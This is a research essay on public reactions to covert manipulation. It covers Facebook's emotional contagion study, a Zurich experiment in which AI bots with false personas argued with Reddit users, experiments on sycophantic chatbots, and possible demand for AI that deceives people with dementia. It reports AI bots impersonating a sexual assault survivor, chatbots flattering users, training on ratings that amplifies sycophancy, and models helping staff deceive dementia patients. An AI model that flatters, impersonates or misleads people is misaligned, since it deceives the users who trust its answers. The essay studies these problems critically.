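For one week in January 2012, Facebook altered the News Feeds of nearly 700,000 users to study whether emotions spread between friends. Bit by Bit's *Emotional Contagion* explains that the researchers randomly hid some posts with negative words from one group and some posts with positive words from another. Two other groups served as comparisons. People who saw fewer positive posts used slightly fewer positive words, and people who saw fewer negative posts used slightly more of them.

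The researchers wanted, among other things, to test a claim that friends' cheerful posts make people unhappy. They did not tell users about the experiment, and those who learned of it heard about it from the news after the study came out in June 2014. By then nobody could find out whether their own feed had been affected.

According to Research Live's *Emotion proves contagious on Facebook*, the researchers maintained that users had given informed consent by accepting Facebook's data policy. A group of ethicists quoted by BioEdge offered better defences. Some thought the experiment was consistent with what users could reasonably expect of Facebook, while others argued that it added little or no risk and that asking for consent might have biased the results. Discover's *Facebook experiments on users faces blowback* reports that the journal that published the study nevertheless issued an expression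 of concern, acknowledging that participants may not have had a chance to opt out.

Hallinan, Brubaker and Fiesler (2019), in *Unexpected expectations*, read 2,790 comments on 20 news articles about the experiment and found four common reactions:

- **Living in a lab.** Some people objected to being experimented on at all, and compared themselves to guinea pigs.
- **Manipulation anxieties.** Others feared what a company could do with power over people's moods. Some had not known that an algorithm chose what they saw, and were upset about that too.
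- **"Wake up, sheeple."** A third group had always distrusted Facebook and blamed users for being surprised.
- **No big deal.** The rest thought the experiment was ordinary business practice, no worse than advertising.

In a poll of *Guardian* readers, 84% said they had lost trust in Facebook and 66% were considering closing their accounts. The respondents were self-selected, and those considering closing their accounts may not have done so.

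A survey conducted within days of the controversy found calmer reactions. In *Using Ethical-Response Surveys to Identify Sources of Disapproval and Concern*, Schechter and Bravo-Lillo (2014) asked 3,539 Americans on Mechanical Turk whether researchers should be allowed to carry out an experiment like Facebook's. Among respondents who read an accurate description, 24% of those who had not heard of the real experiment said no, compared with 46% of those who had. News coverage may have turned people against the experiment, or critics of Facebook may have been more likely to follow the news. The coverage also stressed the lack of consent, which the survey's description did not mention.

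Schechter and Bravo-Lillo also varied how they described the experiment. When the description said the researchers would only add positive posts, 20% of respondents would not want someone they cared about to take part, compared with 35% for the original version. Removing the claim that the research could help protect vulnerable users made almost no difference. People seem less bothered by a hidden influence if it is pleasant, but a stated good purpose does little to reassure them.

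### Covert persuasion on Reddit

On r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with 3.8 million users, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used AI to write replies and posted them from accounts that appeared to belong to ordinary users. The personas included a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*.

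Forum users award a "delta" to a comment that changes their view. The Decoder reports that the bots posted 1,783 comments and received 137 deltas, about one for every 13 comments. The bots could therefore persuade people, but measuring how much the AI or the false identities contributed would require a comparison with similar human comments.

The forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025 and called it psychological manipulation. Ben Lee, Reddit's chief legal officer, described it as "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level", according to The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent*. The researchers replied that they had ethics approval and that the benefits of studying persuasive AI outweighed the risks. They also said they had read every comment before posting it, to keep out harmful content. Simon Willison acknowledged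 this safeguard in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* but still condemned the study.

The university at first stood by its approval but warned the lead researcher, as Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports. The university later promised an investigation, and the researchers decided not to publish their results.

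Their defence is partly reasonable, since people may respond differently if they know they are arguing with a bot, and others may use the same methods with worse intentions. But the need to hide the AI does not explain why a bot claimed to have survived a sexual assault. That lie exploited readers' sympathy, and many people would also have objected if a human researcher had told it.

### Secrecy, loss of choice and the decision-maker

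The four cases combine several things that people might object to.

| Case | Did people know? | Could they avoid it? | Who decided? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seat-belt interlock | Yes | Only by disabling it | Federal regulators |
| ChatGPT's router | In general, but not at each switch | Not within ChatGPT | OpenAI |
| Facebook experiment | No | No | Facebook and academics |
| Reddit experiment | No | No | University researchers |

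The seat-belt interlock is the clearest evidence that people resent losing a choice, because nobody concealed it. They do not seem to have resented it simply out of hostility to government. In a 1978 poll, Americans preferred by two to one that the government require automatic crash protection in new cars rather than use technology or the law to force people to wear belts. Requiring airbags also takes away a choice, since buyers can no longer get a car without them, but airbags do not interrupt drivers' routines, whereas drivers had to deal with the interlock every time they started the engine.

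On Reddit, people objected mainly to the secrecy and lack of consent. They came to the forum to have their views challenged, so they are unlikely to have minded persuasion itself. The moderators were not against research either. Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* (2025) reports that the moderators contrasted the Zurich study with OpenAI research that had used the forum's data without experimenting on people who had not consented.

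The decision-maker's reputation may matter too. Schechter and Bravo-Lillo found that 24% of respondents would forbid the experiment when it was attributed to Facebook, compared with 19% for an unnamed social network and 16% for Twitter. Neither difference from Facebook was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons, so this is weak evidence, but it fits the experiments in which people judged the same nudge differently depending on its sponsor. Distrust of OpenAI had specific causes. During the launch of GPT-5, the company had asked GPT-4o to write its own eulogy, and in November 2025 an employee wrote that he hoped the model would die soon.

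### What complaints and silence reveal

More than 98% of the letters to NHTSA opposed the interlock, but people who complain are rarely typical. When the IIHS surveyed drivers of 1974 cars, "at least 29 per cent" named the interlock among the features they liked least. That result is consistent with many drivers being indifferent or even grateful, but it may understate the hostility, since drivers could dislike the interlock without ranking it among the worst features of their car.

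Similarly, the #keep4o posts came from 6,270 accounts, averaging almost ten posts each, while ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users. The hashtag also selects people who wanted to keep GPT-4o. Someone whom the router had helped when they were distressed would have had little reason to use the hashtag, and might not have known the router was involved. The posts are therefore good evidence of what dissatisfied users objected to, but not of how common dissatisfaction was.

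A small group of angry people can still change policy, whatever the quieter majority thinks, because they cancel subscriptions and vote. OpenAI restored GPT-4o in August 2025 after protests, and Congress acted on the interlock partly because of constituents' letters.

Silence is even harder to interpret. For over two years, Facebook's users did not complain about the experiment because they had not heard of it. Reddit users awarded deltas to the bots because they, too, did not know about the experiment they were in. Other people know about a practice but put up with it because they see no alternative, like some of the commenters who had always expected the worst of Facebook.

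Silence is more informative once people know what happened to them. Schechter had helped run an earlier experiment in which participants believed they were evaluating online games, but the researchers were testing whether they would heed a security warning. The researchers then explained the deception and asked whether such an experiment should go ahead. Of the 764 who answered, 93% said it definitely or probably should, and 3% said it should not. But unlike the r/changemyview users, these participants had agreed to take part in a university study, and the deception could not harm them.

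## What users choose: agreeable, challenging and restrictive chatbots

Experiments can show what most users want more reliably than complaints or silence can. In these experiments, ordinary people talk to different kinds of chatbot and then rate them or choose between them. Most study sycophancy, because researchers can easily instruct a chatbot to agree or disagree with its user. They generally find that people prefer chatbots that agree with them, even about disputes in which most outsiders think they were wrong.

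### Chatbots that agree and chatbots that argue

Ordinary chatbots often take the user's side without being told to. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 widely used AI models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The forum had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but on average the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. People who never choose a style for their chatbot therefore probably get a lot of validation by default.

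The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined being one of these posters and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people talked to a version of GPT-4o about a conflict from their own lives. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the participant's behaviour as either justified or unjustified.

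The table shows how much higher or lower people's ratings were when the AI agreed with them, on scales that go up to 7. The figures come from an earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), which covered two of the experiments.

| Rating | Imagined conflict (804 people) | Own conflict (800 people) |
|---|---|---|
| "I was in the right" | +2.07 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −1.34 | −0.49 |
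| Quality of the AI's responses | +0.64 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the AI's ability | +0.47 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the AI's morals | +0.61 | +0.45 |
| Willingness to use it again for such questions | +0.83 | +0.61 |

A single conversation with the agreeable chatbot left people more convinced that they had been right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot more and were more eager to use it again.

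However, the researchers had told the other chatbot to disapprove of whatever the participant had done. People may have been drawn to agreement, or put off by a chatbot that condemned them regardless of the details.

An experiment at the University of Michigan helps separate these effects. Researchers gave 482 American adults a hypothetical dilemma with no objectively right answer, such as whether to forgive a partner who had cheated. Participants made a choice, rated how strongly they believed in it, and then read an AI response that agreed with their reasoning or challenged it.

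According to Gadget's *What happens when AI disagrees with you?* (2026), which republished the university's account, agreement from the AI made participants more confident, but disagreement did not significantly reduce their confidence. Participants whom the AI challenged were more likely to see it as machine-like and bad at understanding emotions, and were less interested in using it for similar conversations.

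A company that makes its chatbot more willing to disagree might therefore lose users without changing many minds. But people can easily dismiss one reply about an imaginary partner, and a longer conversation about a real partner might have more effect.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, gave 500 Americans a choice between three unlabelled chatbots and had them briefly discuss a personal situation with each. One supported the user's views, one questioned them, and one stayed impartial and offered several perspectives.

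When asked which chatbot they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% of participants chose the sycophantic one, well above the third expected by chance. They were especially likely to say that their chosen chatbot understood them best, but no more likely than other participants to say that it gave the most useful advice. People who chose the challenging chatbot more often praised its objectivity.

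However, about 45% preferred one of the other two chatbots. The neutral chatbot may also have been at a disadvantage. The researchers used a second AI step to remove any validating language from its answers, which could have made it seem cold.

### Three weeks of agreement

To test whether people tire of a chatbot that always takes their side, Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. The researchers asked those with a chatbot to have 12 conversations with it over three weeks, about topics such as ending a friendship or neglecting their sleep.

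Users of the sycophantic chatbot felt more understood by it as the weeks passed, although it remembered nothing between conversations. They also rated their conversations as more helpful than users of the other chatbots did, and felt better after them. By the end, they were nearly as inclined to seek personal advice from it as from close friends and family.

Despite these good feelings, users of the agreeable chatbot felt no more understood by other people than users of the neutral chatbot did, and they were slightly less satisfied with their social interactions (5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70). Their enjoyment was a poor guide to whether the conversations were good for them. Agreement may do less harm in everyday use, because the researchers chose topics on which the user might be making a mistake.

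In a separate survey of 228 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that people said they valued understanding and reassurance much more from someone close to them than from AI. They valued practical advice about equally from both. Yet when other people tried the chatbots, the most popular one made them feel more understood than the others did, while its advice seemed no more useful.

### Ratings of conversations that could undermine people's judgment

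Experiments with paid participants leave open whether people react in the same way to the chatbots they use in private. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, studied this with data from Claude, the chatbot made by Anthropic, where two of the four researchers worked. They used AI to classify 1.5 million conversations from a week in December 2025, looking for three kinds of risk:

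- **Distorted beliefs.** The chatbot might confirm a user's unfounded suspicion that relatives and government agencies are watching her.
- **Borrowed value judgments.** It might declare a user's partner "toxic" and tell her to leave, without asking what matters to her.
- **Borrowed actions.** It might write a user's messages to a romantic interest, which he then sends word for word.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. The risk was concentrated in personal matters, and about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed at least a moderate risk of some kind. Users typically took an active part, asking for the validation or the verdict and then building on it.

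To find out what users thought of such conversations, the researchers used a different set of more than 500,000 that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. For all three kinds, conversations with a moderate or severe risk received a larger share of thumbs up than the average conversation.

However, the share of thumbs up was well below average when a conversation contained signs that users had already acted against their own values or adopted a value judgment that was not really theirs. Some had sent a message Claude had drafted and regretted it at once, with comments such as "it wasn't me". When users seemed to have adopted a false belief, the share was still above average.

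People may like this kind of help until they see its consequences, but the comparison that suggests this is partly circular. The researchers identified harmful actions largely by users' expressions of regret, and people who have just expressed regret will naturally give fewer thumbs up. Users who sent the message and were pleased with the result would not have been in this group.

The ratings from users with false beliefs are more revealing, because people cannot mark a chatbot down for an error they have not noticed. Ruth would probably give a thumbs up to an assistant that told her not to worry about a few missed pills, and she might never learn otherwise. The ratings do not show how the same users would have rated a more careful answer, and people who rate conversations may not be typical.

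### How ratings can turn into flattery

Users' ratings matter beyond research because companies use them to train chatbots. The process can produce flattery even if nobody at the company wants it:

1. Users rate the chatbot's answers or choose between two of them.
2. The company trains a second AI system, called a preference model, to predict which answers users will like. It gives each answer a score.
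3. The company adjusts the chatbot so that it produces more of the answers that score highly.
4. Users rate the new version, and the company can use these ratings in the next round.

If users like agreeable answers slightly more, the preference model scores those answers slightly higher, and step 3 can magnify the difference. Suppose a chatbot answers a question with flattery half the time and frankly the other half, and 55% of users prefer the flattery. In a standard version of the method, the flattering answer then scores higher by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. Full training multiplies the odds of a flattering answer by e^(0.2/β), where β is a setting that limits how far the chatbot may move from its earlier behaviour. With β at 0.1, the odds rise from even to about 7.4 to 1.

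The chatbot would now flatter users 88% of the time, although 45% of them preferred frankness. A small average preference in the ratings can therefore produce a strong tendency in the chatbot.

Something like this seems to have happened with GPT-4o. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made the model noticeably more flattering, and three days later it began to withdraw the update. OpenAI later explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* that it had added a training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It believed this had weakened the main signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

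Before its release, the update did well in OpenAI's standard tests, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy and released the update. It later suspected that other changes, such as those to the model's memory of users, had also contributed. The case is therefore consistent with the mechanism but does not prove that ratings alone were responsible.

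The public backlash is also evidence of what users prefer. The people in the trial apparently liked the new version, but many others objected once the flattery became obvious. Perhaps people enjoy praise that seems sincere, and enjoy it less after seeing the chatbot give the same praise to other people's bad ideas.

Companies also train chatbots in other ways, which can offset the effect of raw ratings. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 artificial conversations that invited the chatbot to take over the user's judgment, generated 32 answers to each, and had the preference model pick the best from samples of increasing size. The picks were about as likely as the average answer to undermine the user's judgment, whereas users' ratings would suggest a strong preference for such answers.

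### Users who saw their own habits

People may feel differently about their chatbot use when they can look back over months of it. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026), which has the same lead researcher as the experiments on interpersonal conflict, gave 52 Americans that opportunity. The "oracles" are chatbots that people treat as authorities on personal questions with no objectively right answer.

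Participants uploaded their ChatGPT or Claude histories, about 140,000 messages in all. An AI system sorted their personal questions into those that asked the chatbot to make a judgment, such as "Was my manager unfair to criticize me?", and those that asked for help in forming one, such as a question about what factors might shape whether the criticism was fair.

Before seeing the results, participants ranked the ways they used AI. Only 12 of the 52 correctly identified their most frequent use. They tended to overestimate how often they asked for help with their own thinking and underestimate how often they asked for a verdict, a decision or a finished message.

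After seeing the results, 23 participants reported using AI more than they would like, 25 about the right amount and 4 less than they would like. When asked to describe one change they would make, 19 said they would rely on it less as an oracle, while 7 wanted to use AI more. They also described how they would like a chatbot to answer personal questions:

| Preferred response | Participants |
|---|---|
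| Mostly help me reach my own conclusion | 22 |
| An equal balance | 24 |
| Mostly tell me what to do | 6 |

Few participants wanted a chatbot that mostly made up their minds for them, although many had been using one that way. This is one of the few comparisons of stated and actual behaviour in the same people. The finding deserves some caution because the report labelled the two kinds of use "Tell me what to think or do" and "Help me work it out myself". Few people would be proud to see the first label on most of their messages, and some participants may have promised to change because it seemed the right thing to say. The researchers did not follow up to see whether they changed.

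Asking for a verdict also doesn't mean accepting it. Ruth might ask an assistant whether her daughter's message sounds annoyed, much as she would ask a friend, and then decide for herself. The study measured how people phrased their questions, and the researchers acknowledge that it did not measure what people did with the answers.

In another part of the study, 200 online workers compared the directive answers that chatbots usually give with less directive ones. They preferred the directive answers overall, but when asked which answer would better help them develop their own interpretation, they chose the less directive one. A company that asked its users this second question would collect different ratings, and training on them could produce a different chatbot.

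### Restrictions in plain sight

A chatbot can also push people to think for themselves by being harder to use. Unlike flattery, a restriction of this kind is obvious to the user. Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, built six versions:

- The user must write at least 20 words, and the answer is only about half as long as what she wrote.
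- The user must draft her own answer before the chatbot gives one.
- The answer is blurred except while the user holds down four keys in different corners of the keyboard.
- The answer disappears after 15 seconds, and the user has to unlock it again.
- The chatbot replies with a single sentence.
- The chatbot replies only with questions.

The researchers had already dropped some harsher ideas, such as shaking text and long waits, because these mostly obstructed people or could feel like a punishment.

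Twenty-four people then did short writing tasks with the restricted chatbots and with an ordinary one. All six restrictions made the tasks slower and more demanding but also gave people a stronger sense that the writing was their own. The effects on people's memory of the material were less consistent. The same restriction could help one person and hinder another, depending on their goals.

People can evidently get something they value from a restriction that makes their work harder. But the study required these participants to use the restricted chatbots, so it cannot show how many would choose to turn a restriction on or leave it on for a month. Chatbot users who dislike a restriction can also open a competitor's website in seconds, while drivers who disliked the seat-belt interlock had to rewire their cars. Restrictions that users choose for themselves therefore seem more likely to last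 than ones a company imposes.

A chatbot can also be restrictive by sometimes declining to give advice. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) examines systems that tell users when they will and won't advise. If a chatbot declines to answer the questions it would probably get wrong, the advice it does give is better on average. The paper investigates whether abstaining in this way makes people more receptive to the remaining advice and reduces the mental effort of dealing with it, and whether the effects depend on perceived expertise.

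Users' reactions probably depend a good deal on why a chatbot declines to answer. A user loses little if a chatbot won't guess whether two drugs interact and tells her to ask a pharmacist. She may be much less patient with one that could answer but declines so that she will work it out herself. An experiment on abstention would have to vary the stated reason to find out whether users accept the second kind of refusal.

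### Whether people want to be flattered

The popularity of agreeable chatbots is weak evidence that people are happy to be misled if it makes them feel better, partly because many users do not know that they are being flattered. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments on interpersonal conflict, participants called the agreeable chatbot objective or fair about as often as the disapproving one. They may have thought they were getting an honest second opinion that happened to be in their favour.

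In the published version of their paper, Cheng and colleagues report a test of one kind of disclosure. They told some participants that a reply came from an AI system and others that it came from a person, which made no significant difference to how far the reply swayed them. But learning that a reply came from AI is quite different from learning that the AI would have agreed with almost anything.

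But ignorance is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, people who chose the sycophantic chatbot were no more likely than others to say that its advice was the most useful. Many of them therefore probably wanted something other than good advice. This isn't irrational, because people sometimes want comfort more than instruction, and a friend who takes their side after a bad day hasn't necessarily deceived them.

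Flattery also isn't usually benevolent in the way paternalism requires. A chatbot that has learned to flatter from users' ratings says whatever tends to please them, whether or not it is good for them. Someone could enjoy that and still object to an assistant that lied to her for the sake of her health. Protests over model routing, which OpenAI defended as a safety measure, show that some people who are fond of a warm chatbot strongly dislike having decisions made for them.

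Some of the apparent preference for agreement may also be a preference for kindness. In the first experiment with imagined conflicts, the researchers varied the tone of the replies separately from their content. Agreement increased people's willingness to return by about 0.57 points less when the reply sounded like a close friend than when it sounded like a machine. The result was only just statistically significant, but it fits the reasons people gave Ibrahim and colleagues for their choice, which were mostly about feeling understood. If the result is right, a company could keep many of its users with a chatbot that disagrees gently. When Ruth is told that her missed pills don't matter, she may like the reply mainly because it doesn't scold her.

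A better experiment would offer people the same chatbots with and without honest labels, such as "supports your view even when the evidence is against it". It would also vary how warm each chatbot sounded and let people choose again after a few weeks of use. If the flattering chatbot lost most of its popularity when labeled, that would mean people had mistaken flattery for good advice. If some people still chose it after reading the label, their choices would be much better evidence of a real taste for flattery than survey ratings of willingness to buy a deceptive AI agent based on a short description.

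## How these attitudes could create demand for deceptive assistants

No published study seems to have measured how many people would buy an AI assistant because it deceives someone. Sarkadi and colleagues came closest when they asked how willing people would be to hire a deceptive AI system, but participants who imagined gaining from the deception were no keener than anyone else. The case that a market could exist therefore rests on what carers, families and users already do, plus a good deal of inference. Demand could arise in three ways:

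- **Someone buys deception for another person.** Ruth's daughter chooses an assistant because it will tell Ruth that her doctor is checking her pills.
- **A user agrees to it in advance.** Ruth tells the assistant to lie to her whenever that would keep her healthy.
- **Users reward falsehoods without asking for them.** Ruth gives a thumbs up to comforting answers, and the company trains the assistant to produce more of them.

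Most of the evidence concerns buyers who want to mislead someone else, and most of that comes from dementia care.

### Carers who already lie

"Therapeutic lying" means lying to a person with dementia for their benefit. *The use of deception in dementia-care robots* (Cox, Cheong and Ooi, 2023) lists several uses, such as getting someone to take medicine, avoiding aggression and saving time on explanations. If a resident asks where her dead parents are, a carer might reply that they will come tomorrow.

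Lying to people in care is very common. *Fake bus stops for persons with dementia?* cites earlier research in which more than 90% of carers occasionally lied to the people they looked after. Most of the Brazilian speech and language therapists surveyed for *Therapeutic lying* had also lied to patients, for example to calm them or to stop them from leaving the building.

People with memory problems accept some such lies. Casey, Lynch and colleagues (2020), in *To Lie or Not to Lie*, held focus groups in Ireland with 14 people with memory problems and 18 carers. Everyone considered it unacceptable to lie deliberately to deceive, but participants accepted a "good lie" or "white lie" in certain circumstances. White lies are also deliberate, so participants probably used the word "deceive" only for lies they disapproved of.

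However, carers and researchers usually decide which deceptions are acceptable for people with dementia, who seldom have much say (Wang, Perugia and colleagues, *Social Robots for People Living with Dementia*, 2025).

### Whether carers want a machine to do it

Carers who tell such lies themselves may still not want a machine to do so. Wangmo, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Ethical Blind Spots in the Use of New Technologies*, interviewed 67 people in Switzerland: 27 older people, 17 family carers and 23 professional carers. Participants watched a video of Pepper, a humanoid robot, and some discussed whether it should speak in a relative's voice.

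Most reactions were negative. One older person said, "That would deceive me, I don't want that." A family carer did not want his father to mistake the robot for him, and some professional carers worried that residents would stop trusting the staff.

One professional carer did want such a robot for her own mother, who had dementia. Her mother's carers had once phoned her at work while her mother raged in the background. She could not leave and no other relative was available, so she would have been glad to send a Pepper robot that spoke in her voice. Demand may depend more on moments like this than on what people think of deception in general. The interviews took place in 2021 and 2022, when a convincing cloned voice was still a fairly unfamiliar idea.

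Objections may also weaken with experience. Cox and colleagues cite a study of robot pets in nursing homes in which people worried that residents would mistake the pets for real animals, but mostly became comfortable after seeing them in use. The care professionals in *The ethics of pet robots in dementia care settings* were more concerned with residents' wellbeing than with the deception. But a doctor in *Ethical concerns with the use of intelligent assistive technology* felt that using robots meant deceiving people. A robot cat is also a much milder deception than a voice that claims to be someone's son.

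Institutions could create demand that families would not have had on their own. For *Is there a role for artificial intelligence in end-of-life care* (2026), Oh, Parker Oliver and colleagues interviewed 30 people in the United States who were caring for a relative with dementia in hospice care. Only three had used AI tools for caregiving, but one caregiver said that a recommendation from the hospice team would be almost a "seal of approval". If a hospice offered an AI companion that told comforting lies, some families might accept it without having looked for one.

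### Families who have paid for it

A few families have already bought this kind of deception. After a Chinese man died in a road accident, his family hired a team led by Zhang Zewei to create a digital version of him. According to Yan in the *South China Morning Post*, it had regular video calls with his mother, who was in her eighties. CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, reports that she believed her son was still alive. Zhang performed the call himself, with the son's face and voice laid over his own, so this was a human impostor using AI tools, not an autonomous assistant.

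Sixth Tone described an earlier case in which a man called Yang paid for a paternalistic lie. He gave Zhang about 10,000 yuan ($1,387) to impersonate Yang's dead uncle on a video call to Yang's grandmother, and asked Zhang to keep the conversation short so that she would not become suspicious.

It is unclear how many others have done the same. City News Service reports that Zhang's company has made avatars for more than 1,000 bereaved families since 2023, but many of those customers presumably knew what the avatar was and wanted to talk to it themselves. Cost is becoming less of an obstacle, since some Chinese online shops charge only about 100 yuan to add a cloned voice to an animated photograph.

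Zhang told the news agency AFP, in a report carried by The Vibes, that his firm always works with the family's consent. In the case of the dead son, the people who bought the deception consented, but the mother did not know about it.

The evidence on other buyers is much thinner. *Mom Who Travels For Work Builds AI Clone of Herself* (Landymore, 2026) describes a mother whose 15-year-old son could ask the clone for advice. Her case shows that a parent may want an AI stand-in, but there is no sign that she wanted it to mislead him.

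Governments have bought companions too. *Companion robots to mitigate loneliness among older adults* (Berridge, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) cites a report that agencies in 21 US states gave more than 20,000 robot pets to lonely older people. Most recipients probably knew that the pets were robots. The idea that these attitudes could create demand among employers is pure inference. A company might want software that exaggerates health risks to get its staff to take breaks, but it would be hard to tell whether this was for the employees' good or the company's.

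### When the buyer does not bear the loss

People feel differently about such deceptions when they imagine being deceived themselves. Berridge and colleagues asked American adults how comfortable they would be if they had dementia and their main carer let them believe that an AI companion was human.

| | Uncomfortable | Comfortable |
|---|---|---|
| Under 65 | 64% | 36% |
| 65 and over | 73% | 27% |
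| Everyone | 69% | 31% |

The 825 respondents were volunteers in an Oregon research programme, nearly all white and mostly well educated, so the exact percentages may not hold elsewhere. The survey also did not ask the same people what they would choose as carers, so it does not show directly whether people want for their parents what they would refuse for themselves.

A simple model shows why they might. Suppose a lie brings a benefit *b* if the target does not discover it and a loss *L* if she does, and that the probability of discovery is *d*. The lie is worth telling, on average, if

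*b*(1 − *d*) > *dL*.

The following numbers are invented for illustration. Let the benefit be 1 and the chance of discovery 5%.

- For a carer who would lose only 4, the expected result is 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 4 = +0.75.
- For a target who would lose 49, because she could no longer rely on her assistant's warnings or her family's word, it is 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 49 = −1.50.

With these losses, the lie benefits the carer if the chance of discovery is below 20%, but benefits the target only if it is below 2%. Between 2% and 20%, the carer would pay for the lie and the target would refuse it, even though they agree about the benefit and the risk.

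Demand should therefore be strongest among buyers who would not suffer from the target's loss of trust, which might include distant relatives and insurers. A daughter who sees her mother every day might have to live with her mother's distrust, and the professional carers who worried about losing residents' trust would also suffer some of the harm.

Lies are also less risky for a person with late-stage dementia, who may never notice them and may soon forget them if she does. This may partly explain why participants in the experiment by Rosero and colleagues tended to approve when a robot lied to a woman with Alzheimer's disease about her dead husband. Lying is riskier in early dementia, when the person can still notice contradictions and remember them.

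The model assumes that a lie does harm only if someone discovers it. If deception also wrongs people who never find out, the target would be worse off than in the model, and the gap between the target and the carer would be wider.

### Agreeing to lies in advance

Some people might want an assistant to mislead them. Kambhampati (2019), in *Challenges of Human-Aware AI Systems*, suggests that a personal assistant with a good model of its user's mind could tell her white lies to make her eat healthily. But she would not believe these lies if she had asked for them.

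Open-label placebos help some patients even though they know they are taking a placebo, so the benefit does not depend on deception. If anything, this is a reason to expect less demand for deception, because an honest version may provide some of the same benefit.

Conversations with imitations of the dead may be similar. Hulick (2026), in *AI ‘ghosts’ can comfort mourners*, reports a small study in which chatbot versions of dead relatives comforted people even when the chatbots got facts wrong. The mourners presumably knew they were talking to software. In deepfake therapy, patients talk to a realistic imitation of someone, such as a dead relative, and also know it is fake. Even so, *Promising for patients or deeply disturbing?* warns that patients could become too attached to it or start to lose track of what is real.

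A clock set ten minutes fast is a more instructive exception. It can get its owner out of the house on time, but only when she is too sleepy or hurried to subtract ten minutes. If her husband instead sets it fast by some amount between zero and ten minutes and doesn't tell her how much, she can't correct for it. Her uncertainty makes her leave early in case the clock is right, but it also means she doesn't know what time it is.

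General advance consent resembles the second clock. Ruth could let her assistant lie to her without telling her when, but she would then trust its honest messages less, like the drivers who were warned about the car's display. If she allowed lies only about her blood pressure pills, she could trust the assistant's other messages, but she would immediately suspect any surprising message about the pills.

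Someone in the early stages of dementia could record whether carers or machines may later lie to her, for example by saying that her husband will be home soon. If she agrees, she may have forgotten doing so by the time she hears the lie, and believe it. Berridge and colleagues asked respondents about something close to this kind of permission, and about three in ten were comfortable with the idea. A care home that asked for permission would therefore probably get more refusals than agreements, and it would have to respect the refusals. It would also have to decide what to do if a woman who had agreed later begged people to tell her the truth.

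### Rewarding falsehoods without asking for them

Demand can also arise without anyone wanting deception. Users tend to give good ratings to chatbots that agree with them, and training on those ratings can produce sycophancy. There is good evidence for this effect, but it doesn't show that ratings would also produce paternalistic lies.

Ratings given right after a message reward whatever pleases people at that moment. "Don't worry about the pills you missed" would get a high rating, while a false claim that her doctor is watching would probably annoy Ruth and get a low one. A company would be more likely to get lies like the one about the doctor if it trained the assistant on results, such as how many pills users took. An insurer might prefer to train on results, and the assistant could learn to deceive without its engineers intending it.

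In dementia care, the person who rates an AI companion may not be the person it lies to. A carer who sees that her father is calm might give the companion five stars without knowing what it told him. No study seems to have tested whether such ratings would make companions less honest.

Ordinary chatbots may already help carers who want to deceive patients. Kolb (2026), in *When AI Tells You What You Want to Hear*, asked four AI models about fake bus stops, which some nursing homes install so that people with dementia who want to leave will sit and wait for a bus that never comes. Each model received five prompts, five times each, ranging from a neutral question to a ward manager's request for help setting up a stop. Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the four models, also graded all the answers against seven criteria, such as whether they mentioned the deception and recommended honest alternatives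 first. The table gives the average number of criteria met for three of the prompts.

| Model | Neutral question | "Would you recommend" it? | Ward manager wants help |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7.0 | 6.4 | 4.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.2 | 5.4 | 3.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.4 | 5.0 | 1.6 |
| Mistral Large | 6.0 | 5.4 | 0.2 |

Kolb attributes the decline to sycophancy. Mistral Large's results give some support for this, since its score also fell to 3.0 when a nurse asked whether it was true that the bus stops work well. But all four models scored about as well on the request for a recommendation as on the neutral question, and did worst when the user asked for practical help. Assistants usually give instructions when asked for them, so much of the final fall may have happened because the question changed. Either way, a ward manager could get help with a deception and hear little about its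 drawbacks. Buyers may not need a specialised product if a general-purpose assistant will do this.

### Discovery, reputation and liability

Lies become harder to maintain when a machine tells them every day. If each lie has a 5% chance of discovery, a daily lie has a 79% chance of being discovered within 30 days. Cox and colleagues note that therapeutic lies can also lose their effect with repetition, so carers have to invent new ones. An assistant would, however, keep track of what it had said more reliably than tired carers working in shifts.

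A company is more likely to be caught deceiving people than a single family is. If it sold the same deception to 100 households, and each had an independent 5% chance of discovering it, the chance that nobody would find out would be only 0.6%. One angry customer could then tell the others. This should deter companies from secretly deceiving their customers. The deterrent is weaker for a company that openly sells a deceptive companion to carers, because the buyers already know about the deception and the people it misleads are unlikely to read the reviews.

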